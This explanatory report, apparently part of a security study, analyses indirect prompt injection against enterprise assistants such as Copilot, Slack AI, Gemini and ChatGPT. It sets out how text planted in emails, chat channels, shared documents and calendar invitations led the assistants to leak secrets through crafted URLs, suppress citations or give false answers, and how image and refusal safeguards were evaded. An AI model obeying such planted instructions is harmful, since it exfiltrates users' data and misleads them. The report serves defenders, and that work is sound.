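Ravia calls the central step of the attack an "LLM scope violation". He uses the term for cases where an attacker's instructions in untrusted input make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. The idea comes from the principle of least privilege, the security rule that a program should have only the access it needs. An email from outside the company should have little privilege, so it shouldn't be able to direct the model to the company's data.

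He accepts that indirect prompt injection is the best existing category for EchoLeak, but argues that defenders need narrower ones. He compares indirect prompt injection to buffer overflows, a broad family of memory errors. Naming one type, the stack overflow, was important in developing the "stack canary", a known value that a program checks to see whether an attacker has overwritten its memory. Aim has a commercial interest in the new category because it developed a product to guard against attacks of that kind.

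Willison (2025) saw less that was new in EchoLeak, calling it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak is officially classed as an injection flaw, a long-established type of software weakness (GCVE).

The term "scope violation" does separate injections that make the model use private data from those that don't, a distinction that "indirect prompt injection" leaves out. If the supplier's email instructs the assistant to give the payment terms as 10 days, the model can obey without using the company's records, so this is an injection but not a scope violation. If the email instead instructs the assistant to put the company's latest sales figures into a link, the model has to use data that the supplier can't see, so this is both an injection and a scope violation. In terms of Willison's three conditions for data theft, a scope violation happens when untrusted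 content influences how the model uses private data, before any of that data has left.

Aim's email was hard to recognise as an attack because its instructions seemed meant for a person. Ravia considers the email's reference to information outside itself the main warning sign, so a defence could look for such references instead of particular wording.

But legitimate emails also refer to information outside the email. A supplier might write, "Please confirm the order number and delivery address." If the employee asks Copilot to draft a reply, the supplier's words direct the model to company data, as the employee wants. Whether this is a violation depends on what the employee has consented to, which employees rarely spell out. Ravia's definition also counts data as privileged only if it originates inside the organisation. A rival supplier's confidential quotation came from outside, so stealing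 it wouldn't strictly count as a violation, even though the company would want to prevent the theft.

Goldman's article defines the term differently, as tricking a model into accessing or exposing data beyond what it is authorised to handle. That definition fits EchoLeak less well, because the employee was authorised to read everything Copilot used, and so Copilot was too. The fault was that an outsider's text could control what Copilot did with the data.

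"LLM scope violation" is best understood as a name for one kind of indirect prompt injection and a goal for designers, rather than as a new underlying weakness. The comparison with stack canaries is optimistic, because a prompt mixes trusted and untrusted text in one sequence and has no definite place to put a canary, as a program's memory does. Enforcing the rule would require tracking where each passage came from and what it could influence.

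### ShadowLeak and later cases

In EchoLeak, the employee's browser sent the request that carried the data. *ShadowLeak*, by Radware, another security company, describes an email attack that didn't need the user's browser. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends 5 to 30 minutes researching a subject and then writes a report. The user had connected it to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web. When the user asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee, the agent read a genuine message from human resources and the attacker's email, which contained hidden instructions. It then opened a URL on the attacker's server that included the employee's name and home address.

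The agent made this request from OpenAI's servers, so the company's network monitoring had no outgoing request to inspect, and nothing appeared on the user's screen. ChatGPT was limited in where it could load images from, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open. The attack differs from EchoLeak slightly less than Radware suggests, because in EchoLeak a vendor's server also made the final request to the attacker. But in EchoLeak the browser had to start the process, so the browser's security policy could have stopped it.

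Radware's first attempts failed. The agent rejected direct requests to send out personal data, and it searched the web for information about a suspicious address instead of opening it. The researchers eventually found wording that they say worked in 100% of repeated tests, though they don't say how many they ran. They reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware published its advisory on 18 September. As with EchoLeak, the research found no victims.

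Microsoft has since disclosed other injection flaws in Copilot that could expose data. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists one from October 2025 that scored 9.3, the same as EchoLeak, and required no user action. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists another from March 2026 that scored 7.1 and required user action. Both entries record no known exploitation. Neither identifies how the attacker's text got in, so the flaws can't be counted as email cases.

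ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* describes a separate fault, in which a coding error led Copilot to process messages labelled "confidential" in Sent Items and Drafts, despite policies that should have excluded them. No attacker was involved, and the fault did not itself send data out of the company. It could still have made an attack like EchoLeak more damaging, because an attacker can use an injected instruction to steal anything that reaches the model's context, including messages the company believed it had excluded.

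## How do chat channels let text in, and what did the Slack AI case show?

Anyone with an employee's address can send them an email, but a company usually has to let an outsider into its chat before they can post there. Once in, the outsider may reach many more people, because an assistant can use a message in a public channel to answer anyone in the company, whereas it could use the supplier's email only to answer employees who had received it.

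### What a chat assistant searches

In Slack, Salesforce's chat service, each company has its own workspace. A "public" channel is open to every full member of the workspace, but not to the wider internet. A private channel is open only to its members.

Slack's AI search draws on the channel messages, direct messages and files that the employee can open. Stanford University tells its Slack users that this includes every public channel in their workspaces, even those they haven't joined. An employee who asks about Acme's payment terms could get an answer from a message in a project channel they didn't know existed. The search includes private channels and direct messages only if the employee belongs to them. Slack says that AI search never returns anything its ordinary search would not.

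The search also covers files unless an administrator turns this off. Slack's *Privacy Principles* lists PDFs, Word documents, presentations and emails uploaded to Slack, and linked documents in Google Drive and SharePoint if the employee has connected those services. Uploading the supplier's email to a public channel would therefore make it searchable by more people, just as saving it to a shared SharePoint site would.

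Other companies' assistants can also search Slack, through a Real-time Search API and a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools. Slack (2026) announced both in February. According to Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*, an app can search public channels once an administrator has approved the app, but it needs the employee's consent to search private channels and direct messages. On plans that include AI search, a query phrased as a question triggers a search by meaning, while a query such as "Acme payment terms", without a question mark, gets a keyword search.

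The API can also return messages posted before and after each match, and an app can then fetch the whole thread. An outsider's reply that doesn't match the question could reach the model this way if another message in the same thread matches.

### Who can post

Slack offers guest accounts for people such as contractors and clients, with access to either a single channel or whichever channels the company chooses. Both kinds of guest can send messages, upload files and write directly to people in their channels, according to Salesforce's *Explore Workspace-Level Non-Administrative Account Types*. A company can have up to five single-channel guests for each paying member, so a firm with 200 paying members could have 1,000.

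A guest's messages in a private channel can inform AI answers only for that channel's members, but messages in a public channel can inform answers for every member of the workspace. An administrator who adds a contractor to a single public channel tightly limits what the contractor can read, but also lets the contractor add text that everyone's AI search can use.

Companies that use Slack can share a channel through Slack Connect, with up to 250 organisations in each channel. The host company chooses between two kinds of invitation. The University of Southern California tells its staff that people with the narrower kind can post messages but can't use apps or invite their coworkers. Being able to post is enough to plant text, and the broader kind also lets a partner bring in colleagues, so the host may not have chosen everyone who can post.

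The Real-time Search API includes shared channels in its results. If someone uses an AI app in a shared channel, the API searches only that channel, which stops partners from seeing the company's other messages. But when an employee asks a question outside that channel, a partner's messages can still appear in the answer.

Some people can post without an active account. Someone invited to the workspace who hasn't yet joined can reply to a notification email, and Slack puts the reply in the channel or thread. Slack's table of permissions by role shows that, by default, members can create an email address for a channel. If the company accepts outside mail at that address, anyone who learns it can post.

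Apps can also bring outsiders' text into Slack. If a company uses an app to post every website enquiry in a sales channel, anyone who fills in the form can put text there under the app's name. The documentation for Slack's *assistant.search.context method* describes a field that shows whether a bot posted a message, which Slack suggests developers use when preparing text for a language model. The field would identify the app but not the person who filled in the form. The documentation's sample results contain no comparable field for guests or partners.

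These rules are specific to Slack. Microsoft Teams has its own settings for guests and outside contacts, and a company that uses Teams with Copilot would need to check them separately.

### How the attack on Slack AI worked

In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* described how one message in a public channel could steal data from a private one. PromptArmor, a security company, used an API key as its example. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a service, much like a password. The attack had five steps:

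1. An employee saved an API key in a private channel that had no other members.
2. The attacker, who had an account in the same workspace, created a public channel, added nobody else and posted a message there. The message named the service that the key was for. It instructed the model to answer with an error message and a link, and to put the key in the link's address.
3. The employee asked Slack AI for the key. Slack AI retrieved both the employee's note and the attacker's message.
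4. Slack AI followed the attacker's instructions. Its answer consisted of the false error message and a link inviting the employee to "reauthenticate".
5. When the employee clicked the link, the browser sent the address, with the key in it, to the attacker's server.

The attacker could not open the private channel and didn't know the key. The message contained a placeholder word, which the model replaced with the key when it wrote the answer.

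The attacker had to anticipate the employee's question, at least roughly. Naming the service probably helped, because few other messages in a workspace are likely to mention a particular service's key. PromptArmor suggests, but did not demonstrate, that an attacker might be able to steal any secret without referring to it specifically, since the employee's search also brought up other messages about API keys.

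In a second demonstration, the attacker's message targeted requests to summarize messages from a particular person, such as the employee's manager. Slack AI, the company's own assistant, replied with the attacker's phishing link. This attack did not by itself steal anything from a private channel.

### Why the employee had to click, and what the citation left out

PromptArmor put the key in an ordinary link, which sends nothing until someone clicks it, whereas EchoLeak used an image that needed no click. The false error message gave the employee a reason to click, because someone who has just asked for a key and apparently run into a login problem may well try to log in again.

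The employee also had little chance of tracing the answer to the attacker. Slack AI cited only the private channel where the employee had saved the key. PromptArmor says this broke Slack's rule that an answer should cite every message that contributed to it. The attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results either.

In EchoLeak, the malicious email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it. The message in PromptArmor's demonstration had no such instruction, but Slack AI still didn't cite it. The citation may have been based only on where the key came from, not on where the answer's wording came from, but PromptArmor did not establish the cause. In the phishing demonstration, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were "fairly stochastic", meaning they varied unpredictably. Employees can't rely on such citations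 to reveal a planted message, even if they check every one.

### Was the attacker an outsider?

In both demonstrations, the attacker was a member of the workspace, so someone without an account could not have carried out the attack as PromptArmor showed it. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* gives a coworker as an example of such an attacker.

A guest might have been able to carry out a version of the attack. By default, Slack doesn't let guests create public channels, so a guest could not have hidden the message in an empty one. But a guest in an existing public channel could have posted the same text there, where other people would have been more likely to notice it. PromptArmor doesn't describe testing this with a guest account.

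A complete outsider might be able to do the same through files. On 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI began using uploaded files in its answers. PromptArmor argued that an attacker could now hide instructions in a PDF, for instance in white text, and wait for an employee to download it and upload it to Slack. It called this attack "highly likely" to work but had not tried it, because it had finished testing before the change. Salesforce did not answer SC Media's question about the file route.

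The case therefore shows that a message in one channel could make Slack AI reveal data from another, but not that someone outside the company could get such a message into Slack. According to Slack's documentation, outsiders with guest accounts or access to shared channels can post, but PromptArmor's tests did not cover them.

### Slack's response

Slack asked for more information on 15 August, and PromptArmor sent videos and screenshots. On 19 August, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information the user asked for in the first video came from a public channel, which every member can search without joining, and called this "intended behavior."

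Slack's description of public channels was correct, but it didn't address the flaw. PromptArmor's complaint was that the attacker's message could control what Slack AI did with a private key, not that the employee could read the message. The two companies also disagreed about the facts, because PromptArmor's published account places the key in a private channel. Slack may have misread the video, or the video may have shown something different from the published example.

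PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, saying users needed to know so they could turn off the relevant settings. It said Slack's security team had responded promptly, and it blamed the misunderstanding on how new prompt injection was. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, was more critical, writing that Slack's response showed it did not yet understand the nature and severity of the problem.

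Slack changed its position within a day. Slack (2024) announced on 21 August that it had deployed a patch the day before and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It said the flaw could, "under very limited and specific circumstances", let someone with an account in the same workspace phish other users for certain data. *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, published by ITPro, carries a longer statement in which a spokesperson said the patch prevented attackers from exploiting the flaw. Neither statement explains what the patch changed, so outsiders can't judge whether it would stop a differently worded message.

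Slack was right that the attacker needed an account and the victim had to click, but "phishing" understates what happened. In ordinary phishing, the victim types a password into a fake page, whereas here Slack AI had already found the secret and put it in the link, so one click sent it to the attacker. PromptArmor's timeline ends on 19 August and includes no reply to the patch. SC Media asked PromptArmor for more information but had not heard back by publication.

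### Slack since the patch

Slack has kept the search behaviour it defended in 2024. Members' AI searches cover public channels they never joined, and include files by default. In the January 2026 version of its security page for AI features, Slack says that answers "may include citations" and describes checks for false or poor-quality output, but doesn't mention prompt injection. Slack may well have defences against it, but customers can't assess them from this page.

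Slack opened its search to other companies' assistants in 2026, and a patch to Slack's own AI doesn't necessarily protect those assistants when they retrieve the same messages. Slack requires developers to respect users' permissions and advises them to show sources, but each developer decides how its model treats a message that contains instructions.

### Later cases involving chat

Several later attacks used chat to send out stolen data. Many chat apps fetch any linked page to show a preview of it. If an AI agent posts a link to an attacker's site with private data in the address, fetching the preview sends that data to the attacker before anyone clicks. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025) records a flaw of this kind, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, in an MCP server for Slack that Anthropic had made and no longer supported. The entry describes what the agent processed only as "untrusted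 data", which may not have come from a chat message.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes the same problem more broadly and reports that OpenClaw, an AI agent, was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams with agents built in Copilot Studio as affected. The need for a user to click a link, which limited the 2024 attack on Slack AI, is therefore not a dependable safeguard when an agent can post its own messages.

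Data can also leave through chat in Microsoft's products. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that Copilot Cowork, an agent that works with the user's Microsoft permissions, could send Teams messages and emails without asking for approval. The malicious instructions came from a "skill", a set of instructions added to the agent, not from a Teams message.

*Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which attackers could use chat messages to plant instructions for Google's Gemini in notifications on Android phones. This route depends on the notification on the employee's phone, so excluding a channel from the company's search index would not necessarily block it.

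## How do shared files carry an outsider's text into the index?

The supplier could also put its payment terms in a document. It can share the document from its own account, or an employee can save a copy in a company folder. The company might also let the supplier edit an existing company file. The route affects how soon the assistant can search the text and whose name is on the file.

### Files shared from an outside account

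When the supplier shares a file from its own account, the file stays in the supplier's storage and the employee gets permission to open it. Microsoft builds Copilot's organisation-wide index from SharePoint files, apparently only those on the company's own sites, so the supplier's file probably isn't included. Selecting a company-wide link to a file adds the file to the employee's personal index, but Microsoft doesn't explain whether a link to another company's SharePoint does the same.

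Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) investigated why only some employees could use a shared document in Copilot. Copilot used a document shared by a company-wide link and listed it as a source. According to a broader answer on Microsoft's support forum, Copilot can analyse files shared with the employee unless the company's sharing policies block access. Neither source deals specifically with files shared from outside accounts, so an administrator would have to test this by sharing a file from one.

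Microsoft is also making it easier to ask Copilot about shared files. According to its *Improved capabilities for files with Copilot in OneDrive Web*, employees with a paid Copilot licence will be able to open Copilot from OneDrive's "Shared" view. The company scheduled a public preview for late August 2026 and general release for late December.

The evidence for Google Drive is clearer, because GeminiJack, described below, worked through a Google Doc that an attacker had shared with an employee. How soon Gemini Enterprise can find such a file should depend on how the company has connected Drive. A live search can find the file as soon as Drive's own search can, but an indexed source won't include it until the next routine update.

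With either product, the file still has the supplier's name on it, so an employee who follows a citation to it has a fair chance of noticing that it came from outside.

### Saved copies and invited editors

If an employee downloads the supplier's document and saves it to a shared SharePoint site, it becomes a company file and is indexed in the site's next daily update. If the employee saves it to Drive, the two possibilities are the same as for a file shared from outside. The saved copy normally shows the name of the employee who uploaded it, although a Word document may keep the supplier's name in its properties.

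An outsider who is invited to edit an indexed file can get text into the index quickly. Microsoft says it indexes changes to an existing document immediately. If a company lets a supplier update an indexed delivery schedule in SharePoint, a sentence the supplier adds could reach Copilot before a new document that an employee uploaded the same morning.

The edited file also gives the reader less warning. It normally lists the employee as its creator, and the supplier's name appears only as the latest editor or in the version history. A colleague who sees that someone in purchasing created the schedule has little reason to wonder who wrote a particular line. Google Drive also keeps the original owner's name on a file that someone else has edited.

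A company can restrict what Copilot finds on sites that outsiders can edit. One tool is a restricted content discovery policy, which keeps a site's files out of Copilot and Microsoft 365 search. Until recently the policy made an exception for files the employee had lately viewed or worked on, which Microsoft scheduled for removal in late July 2026. The exception mattered because employees are especially likely to ask Copilot about a supplier's file they have just opened.

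### GeminiJack

GeminiJack, a flaw in Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, shows the first of these routes working from start to finish. Vertex AI Search is a Google Cloud service for building search and recommendation tools. Noma Security, an AI security company, found the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* dates Noma's report to 8 December 2025.

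*GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* (Paganini, 2025) reproduces Noma's description of the attack. The attacker wrote a normal-looking Google Doc and shared it with someone in the target organisation. The document contained instructions for the assistant to search for sensitive terms, such as "acquisition", and put the results in the web address of an image on the attacker's server.

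An employee then made a routine search, such as one for the fourth-quarter budget plans. Gemini Enterprise retrieved the attacker's document, treated its instructions as legitimate and searched the company's Gmail, Calendar and Docs data that it had permission to use. It included the image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the search results to the attacker.

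The employee didn't have to click anything or open the document. But as with EchoLeak, the attack worked only if the employee searched for something that brought up the attacker's text. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* describes the trigger as a "relevant search". An attacker interested in budgets would presumably write a document about budgets. None of these accounts gives a success rate or the number of genuine documents that competed with the planted one.

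EchoLeak could take only what Copilot already had in its context, whereas the instructions in GeminiJack started new searches. An employee's question about budgets could therefore expose emails about an acquisition. These searches could reach only the sources that the company had connected, which Noma says stayed available for every later query. A company that had connected only Drive could have lost less data than one that had also connected its mail and calendars.

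Paganini writes that a single injection could take years of email, the full calendar and entire document stores. SC Media describes a video in which Noma extracted information from a Gemini Enterprise environment, which proves that data could get out but not that a whole archive could. A search returns only a selection of results, and a web address can hold only a limited amount of text, so stealing years of email would probably take many separate answers.

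Noma's report also listed emails and calendar invitations as ways to deliver the same instructions. A company that stopped accepting shared documents from outside would still have been exposed through its email.

### Google's fix

Noma found the flaw in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google confirmed receipt in August. The two companies had resolved the problem by November.

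Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search work with their retrieval and indexing systems. It also separated the two products, so Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same language-model processes as Gemini Enterprise. The separation may stop a flaw in one product from affecting the other, but it wouldn't by itself stop Gemini Enterprise from following instructions in a shared document.

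Noma wrote in a blog post that the fix addressed the underlying confusion between instructions and content. But Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details, and that Noma didn't know whether Google had cleaned the retrieved content, changed how it parsed text or restructured retrieval. As with Slack's patch, outsiders can't judge how much the fix covers.

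UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* describes a check that compares each action an AI agent proposes with what the user wanted, before the action runs. In this kind of attack, the check might catch a mismatch such as a search for "acquisition" in response to a question about budgets. However, the announcement concerns Google's platform for agents and doesn't present the check as part of the GeminiJack fix.

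### AgentFlayer and the uploaded document

Researchers at Zenity, another security company, also used a document to steal data, but their victim had to do more. Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat presented the attack at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. It targeted Connectors, a ChatGPT feature for searching services such as Google Drive and SharePoint. OODA Loop's *A single poisoned document could leak secret data via ChatGPT* notes that the researchers took API keys from a Drive account set up for the demonstration.

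Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a ChatGPT user who had already connected Google Drive. The victim received a document containing instructions in tiny white text, uploaded it to ChatGPT and asked for a summary. The hidden instructions were to skip the summary, search the victim's Drive for API keys and put them in the address of an image. The document placed these instructions within a story about a developer facing a deadline, because ChatGPT tended to refuse to handle sensitive information.

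The first version failed because ChatGPT sent an image's address to a checking service before displaying the image, and the service rejected the researchers' server. But the service accepted images stored on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. An Azure customer can log every request for a stored image, including any data in the address, so the researchers put an image there and read the keys from their log. Aim had got past Copilot's image controls in a similar way.

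Press accounts make the attack sound easier than Zenity's own account does. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that sharing the document with the victim was enough. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025) says the attack required no user interaction. Zenity also calls the attack "0click", but means that the victim didn't have to click anything after uploading the file.

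In AgentFlayer, the victim put the attacker's document straight into the prompt, so it never had to rank in search results. ChatGPT searched Drive only for the keys. The attack therefore shows how dangerous an untrusted file can be once the model reads it, but not that a connector would retrieve a stranger's shared file by itself. GeminiJack is better evidence for that.

An employee could plausibly upload a file that contains hidden instructions, because employees often ask an assistant to summarise a long document from a supplier and can't see white text in a tiny font. Zenity adds that a malicious insider could plant instructions in many existing company files and wait for colleagues to upload one.

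### What ConfusedPilot found in 2024

GeminiJack and AgentFlayer were about stealing data. In August 2024, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and the company Symmetry Systems published *ConfusedPilot*, which was mainly about false content. They set up a fictional company that kept its files in SharePoint and used Microsoft 365 Copilot. A regional manager, Alice, had written a report showing that jacket sales were rising. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, stored a false report in which sales were falling. Bob, the executive sales director, then asked Copilot about jacket sales.

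With the false report alone, Copilot's answer presented both versions and linked to both documents. The researchers counted this as a failed attack because Bob would probably become suspicious. The answer printed in the paper also mixes up the two reports, pairing Alice's revenue figures with Eve's percentage falls. The paper doesn't comment on this, so it could be Copilot's error or a copying mistake.

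Eve then added a sentence claiming that her document overrode all others and telling Copilot to cite nothing else. Copilot now gave only the false version. The sentence worked at the beginning, middle or end of the report. When she added another sentence asking Copilot not to cite the document for privacy reasons, the answer cited no source. In another test, Eve marked her report as confidential, and Copilot refused to answer questions about the sales figures even though Alice's report was still available.

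The failed attack may be the most useful result for the case of the supplier's payment terms. If the assistant retrieves both the contract and a false document, the employee may see that they disagree. The employee loses that protection if the contract isn't in the index or ranks too low to be retrieved, or if the supplier adds an instruction that the model follows.

The researchers also measured how quickly a new file changed Copilot's answers. They placed the file among 100 to 500 genuine documents on the same topic and repeated a question until the answer changed. This took between 74 seconds and just under 12 minutes, depending on the attack and the number of documents. Daily indexing therefore may not give a company a day to remove a bad file. Copilot may have found these files through ordinary keyword search before Microsoft added them to the semantic index, although the researchers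 didn't test this.

### After the file is deleted

*ConfusedPilot* also claims that a deleted "phantom" document could still affect Copilot's answers. After Eve deleted her false report, Bob asked about sales, and Copilot repeated the report's contents with a link that no longer worked. The answer named Alice as the author, although the dead link pointed to Eve's file, so Bob would have had trouble finding out who was responsible.

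Copilot kept using the false report for about 42 seconds after Eve deleted it, or about 74 seconds if she removed only the false text and kept the file. Genuine information lasted longer, up to about three minutes. An attacker who deleted the file or the text to hide the evidence would need the victim to ask the right question within a minute or so.

A false answer can also outlast the file when someone copies the answer into another document. If Bob puts Copilot's figures in his own planning document, that document becomes a new source for answering colleagues' questions, and it bears his name. Deleting Eve's report doesn't correct Bob's document. The same could happen with the supplier's 10-day payment terms if an employee pasted them into a purchasing guide.

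### Who could write to the store, and what has changed

The researchers chose as the attacker an employee who could store and share files in the company drive, because they thought vendors paid too much attention to attacks from outside the company and too little to insiders. Among outsiders, their results apply most directly to people the company has invited to edit files, who have much the same power over those files as Eve had.

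The later attacks in EchoLeak and GeminiJack did not need an insider.

In November 2024, Microsoft's *Semantic index for Copilot* described only an organisation-wide index of files that two or more people could open through a site's permissions. By May 2026, Microsoft's documentation also described a personal index for each employee. A supplier's file that only one employee has opened may now get into the semantic index. Previously, it would have had to be on a shared site.

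The wording that worked in 2024 told the assistant to ignore every other document. It may no longer work, because such an instruction should be relatively easy for Microsoft's classifiers to catch. *ConfusedPilot* recommended such filters but warned that even accurate ones would miss some attacks.

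## How do calendar invitations carry an outsider's text to the assistant?

Suppose the supplier invites the employee in purchasing to an account review next Tuesday and mentions in the invitation's description that its payment terms are 10 days. Depending on the settings, the meeting may be on the calendar even if the employee hasn't answered the invitation, and an assistant that searches the calendar can then read the description.

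Invitations usually arrive as an email with an .ics file, which stores calendar data in a standard format. Calendar software can create an event from the file without waiting for the recipient to accept. With Google Calendar's most open setting, this happens even if the email goes to the spam folder, according to Infobae's *Cómo evitar que un desconocido te llene el calendario del celular* (2026).

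Google's Gemini reads an event's title, time, attendees and description to answer questions about the user's schedule, as Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) explains. The invitation's sender writes the title and description, and researchers have planted instructions in both.

An event may also compete with fewer documents for retrieval than an email does. If the employee asks "What meetings do I have on Tuesday?", the assistant needs all of Tuesday's events, and there may be only five or six. The sender only has to choose a date the employee is likely to ask about, without guessing the question's wording or outranking other documents. This advantage disappears if the employee asks about payment terms, because the event's description then competes with the contract and every other document on the subject.

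### Google Calendar's settings

Google Calendar has three options for adding invitations. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* defines a known sender as someone who is in the user's contacts, belongs to the same organisation or has interacted with the user before.

| Option | What appears without a reply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| From everyone | Any invitation sent directly to the user's address | Events from complete strangers |
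| Only if the sender is known | Invitations from known senders | Events from suppliers and other outside contacts |
| When I respond to the invitation in email | Nothing | Events the user accepts |

None of these options stops the invitation email, so the supplier's text may still reach the assistant through the mailbox even if the event never appears on the calendar.

The known-sender option has other gaps. Exame's *Convites desconhecidos no Google Agenda* (2026) points out that a contact remains "known" after an attacker takes over their account, and that one mistaken click on "I know the sender" admits later invitations from that address. The option might also cause an employee to miss a first meeting with a new client, because the invitation arrives only by email. Google warns that senders may be able to tell that they aren't in the user's contacts.

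Sources disagree about whether Google Calendar adds strangers' invitations by default. Techlicious' *Google Calendar is adding scam billing notices to your schedule* reports that it does unless the user changes the setting, and Infobae agrees. But Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, a help page from a scheduling company, says that by default only people the user has interacted with can add events automatically. Google (2021) left the stricter option off by default when introducing it, which favours the first account. Exame reports that Brown University and Mount Holyoke College have made the known-sender option their own default for students and staff.

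Since August 2026, administrators have been able to limit which options users may choose for adding invitations to their calendars. Previously they could set a default for the whole organisation or for a department, but users could override it, according to Google's *Automatically add events to calendars*. thenote.app's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar* reports that the new control defaults to "From everyone", so a company has to change it to benefit. Changes apply only to future invitations, and events already on the calendar stay there until someone deletes them.

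That month, Google also began letting Workspace users block senders. Blocking a sender removes their existing event and stops their emails too, but TuttoAndroid's *Google Calendar introduce il blocco degli utenti per fermare spam* (2026) notes that administrators can't manage it centrally. Blocking also helps only after an employee has recognised the sender as a problem.

### Outlook's settings

Outlook immediately puts a meeting request on the calendar and marks it as tentative. It does this on desktop, web and mobile, according to *Tentative Meeting Invites in Microsoft 365*, a guide from the support firm CloudAid365.

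Administrators have less control over this in Outlook than in Google Calendar. Exchange Online, the mail service behind Outlook in Microsoft 365, has a setting for tentative entries, but michev.info's *Disabling the AddNewRequestsTentatively option is no longer possible for User/Shared mailboxes* reports that administrators can no longer turn them off for employees' mailboxes. They have more control over meeting rooms, which have their own mailboxes. For example, Microsoft's *Set-CalendarProcessing* shows how to make a room reject requests from anyone outside a chosen group.

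Requests from outside the company may follow a different rule. An older Microsoft page describes a separate checkbox for automatically processing requests from people who aren't in the company's shared address book. Slipstick, an Outlook help site, gives a command for blocking external requests, but lists it under Exchange Server 2013. An administrator can check how Exchange Online behaves today by sending a test invitation from an outside account, then looking at both the calendar and the assistant's answers.

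### Attacks on three Gemini assistants

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed what an assistant might do after reading a malicious invitation. They used their own accounts to attack Gemini's web and mobile applications and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. They assessed the risk to private individuals and didn't test Gemini Enterprise. However, Noma listed invitations among the ways to deliver GeminiJack, which did affect that product.

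In most of the demonstrations, the researchers put instructions in an invitation's title, and the user then asked Gemini about upcoming meetings. Gemini passes such a request to a calendar agent, a component that can use only the calendar's tools. As a safeguard, Google allowed only a central model to start other agents, but the calendar agent returned its results, including the malicious title, to that model. Gemini then followed the planted instructions, waiting for an ordinary reply, such as "thanks", before using another tool.

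The paper describes 14 outcomes in five classes:

- altering the current conversation, so that Gemini produces abuse, spam or phishing links;
- altering Gemini's long-term memory, so that it repeats disinformation in later conversations;
- misusing the calendar's own tools, for instance to delete a meeting;
- starting another agent, to open the windows or switch on the boiler or lights in the user's home;
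- launching apps on an Android phone, to download a file, locate the user, stream video of them through Zoom, steal meeting details or emails, or spread a worm.

The researchers present all 14 as demonstrated, but three have weaker support. For disinformation, they relied on someone else's earlier demonstration. They described phishing and the worm as extensions of attacks they had carried out.

The most relevant outcome for a company is the theft of meeting details, which took two invitations. Gemini put the titles of six meetings into a web address, and when the phone's browser opened the address, it sent the titles to an outside server.

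### What the 73% figure measures

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as posing a high to critical risk. The paper gives no success rates for the attacks.

The researchers adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They scored each threat's impact by its worst effect on the user's finances, daily activities, safety or privacy. They then estimated its likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for attacks that are easier to carry out. A typical attack needed only a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2), no particular timing (3), the user's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a common action by the user (2):

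$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5$$

The researchers call any threat that scores at least 2.4 "very likely". They use a matrix to combine likelihood with impact and get the risk. The theft of meeting details, for example, was very likely and had a severe impact, so its risk was "very high".

None of the six scores measures how often Gemini follows the planted instructions. An attack that worked once in 50 attempts could therefore get the same rating as one that worked every time.

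The percentage doesn't quite match the paper's own list either. The text puts ten of the 14 threats in the high, very high or critical categories, which is 71%. A page for the researchers' talk, also called *Invitation Is All You Need!*, counts 15 exploits, and 11 of 15 would be 73%. The paper may have counted the Zoom attack twice, because the researchers carried it out by both invitation and email.

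### Google's mitigations

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. In a response reprinted in the paper, Google said it had made Gemini ask for confirmation before more sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious links and added classifiers to filter out malicious instructions. It had tested these changes by rerunning the original attacks and many variations, and had released the changes to all users before the paper came out. Google described the attack scenarios as "theoretical", although the researchers had given it videos of their demonstrations.

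Nassi and colleagues also estimated that their proposed defences would reduce every threat to medium risk or lower. They assumed that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of preparation. They made this second rating by the same method as the first, and did not test whether Google's changes had this effect.

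### The Miggo attack

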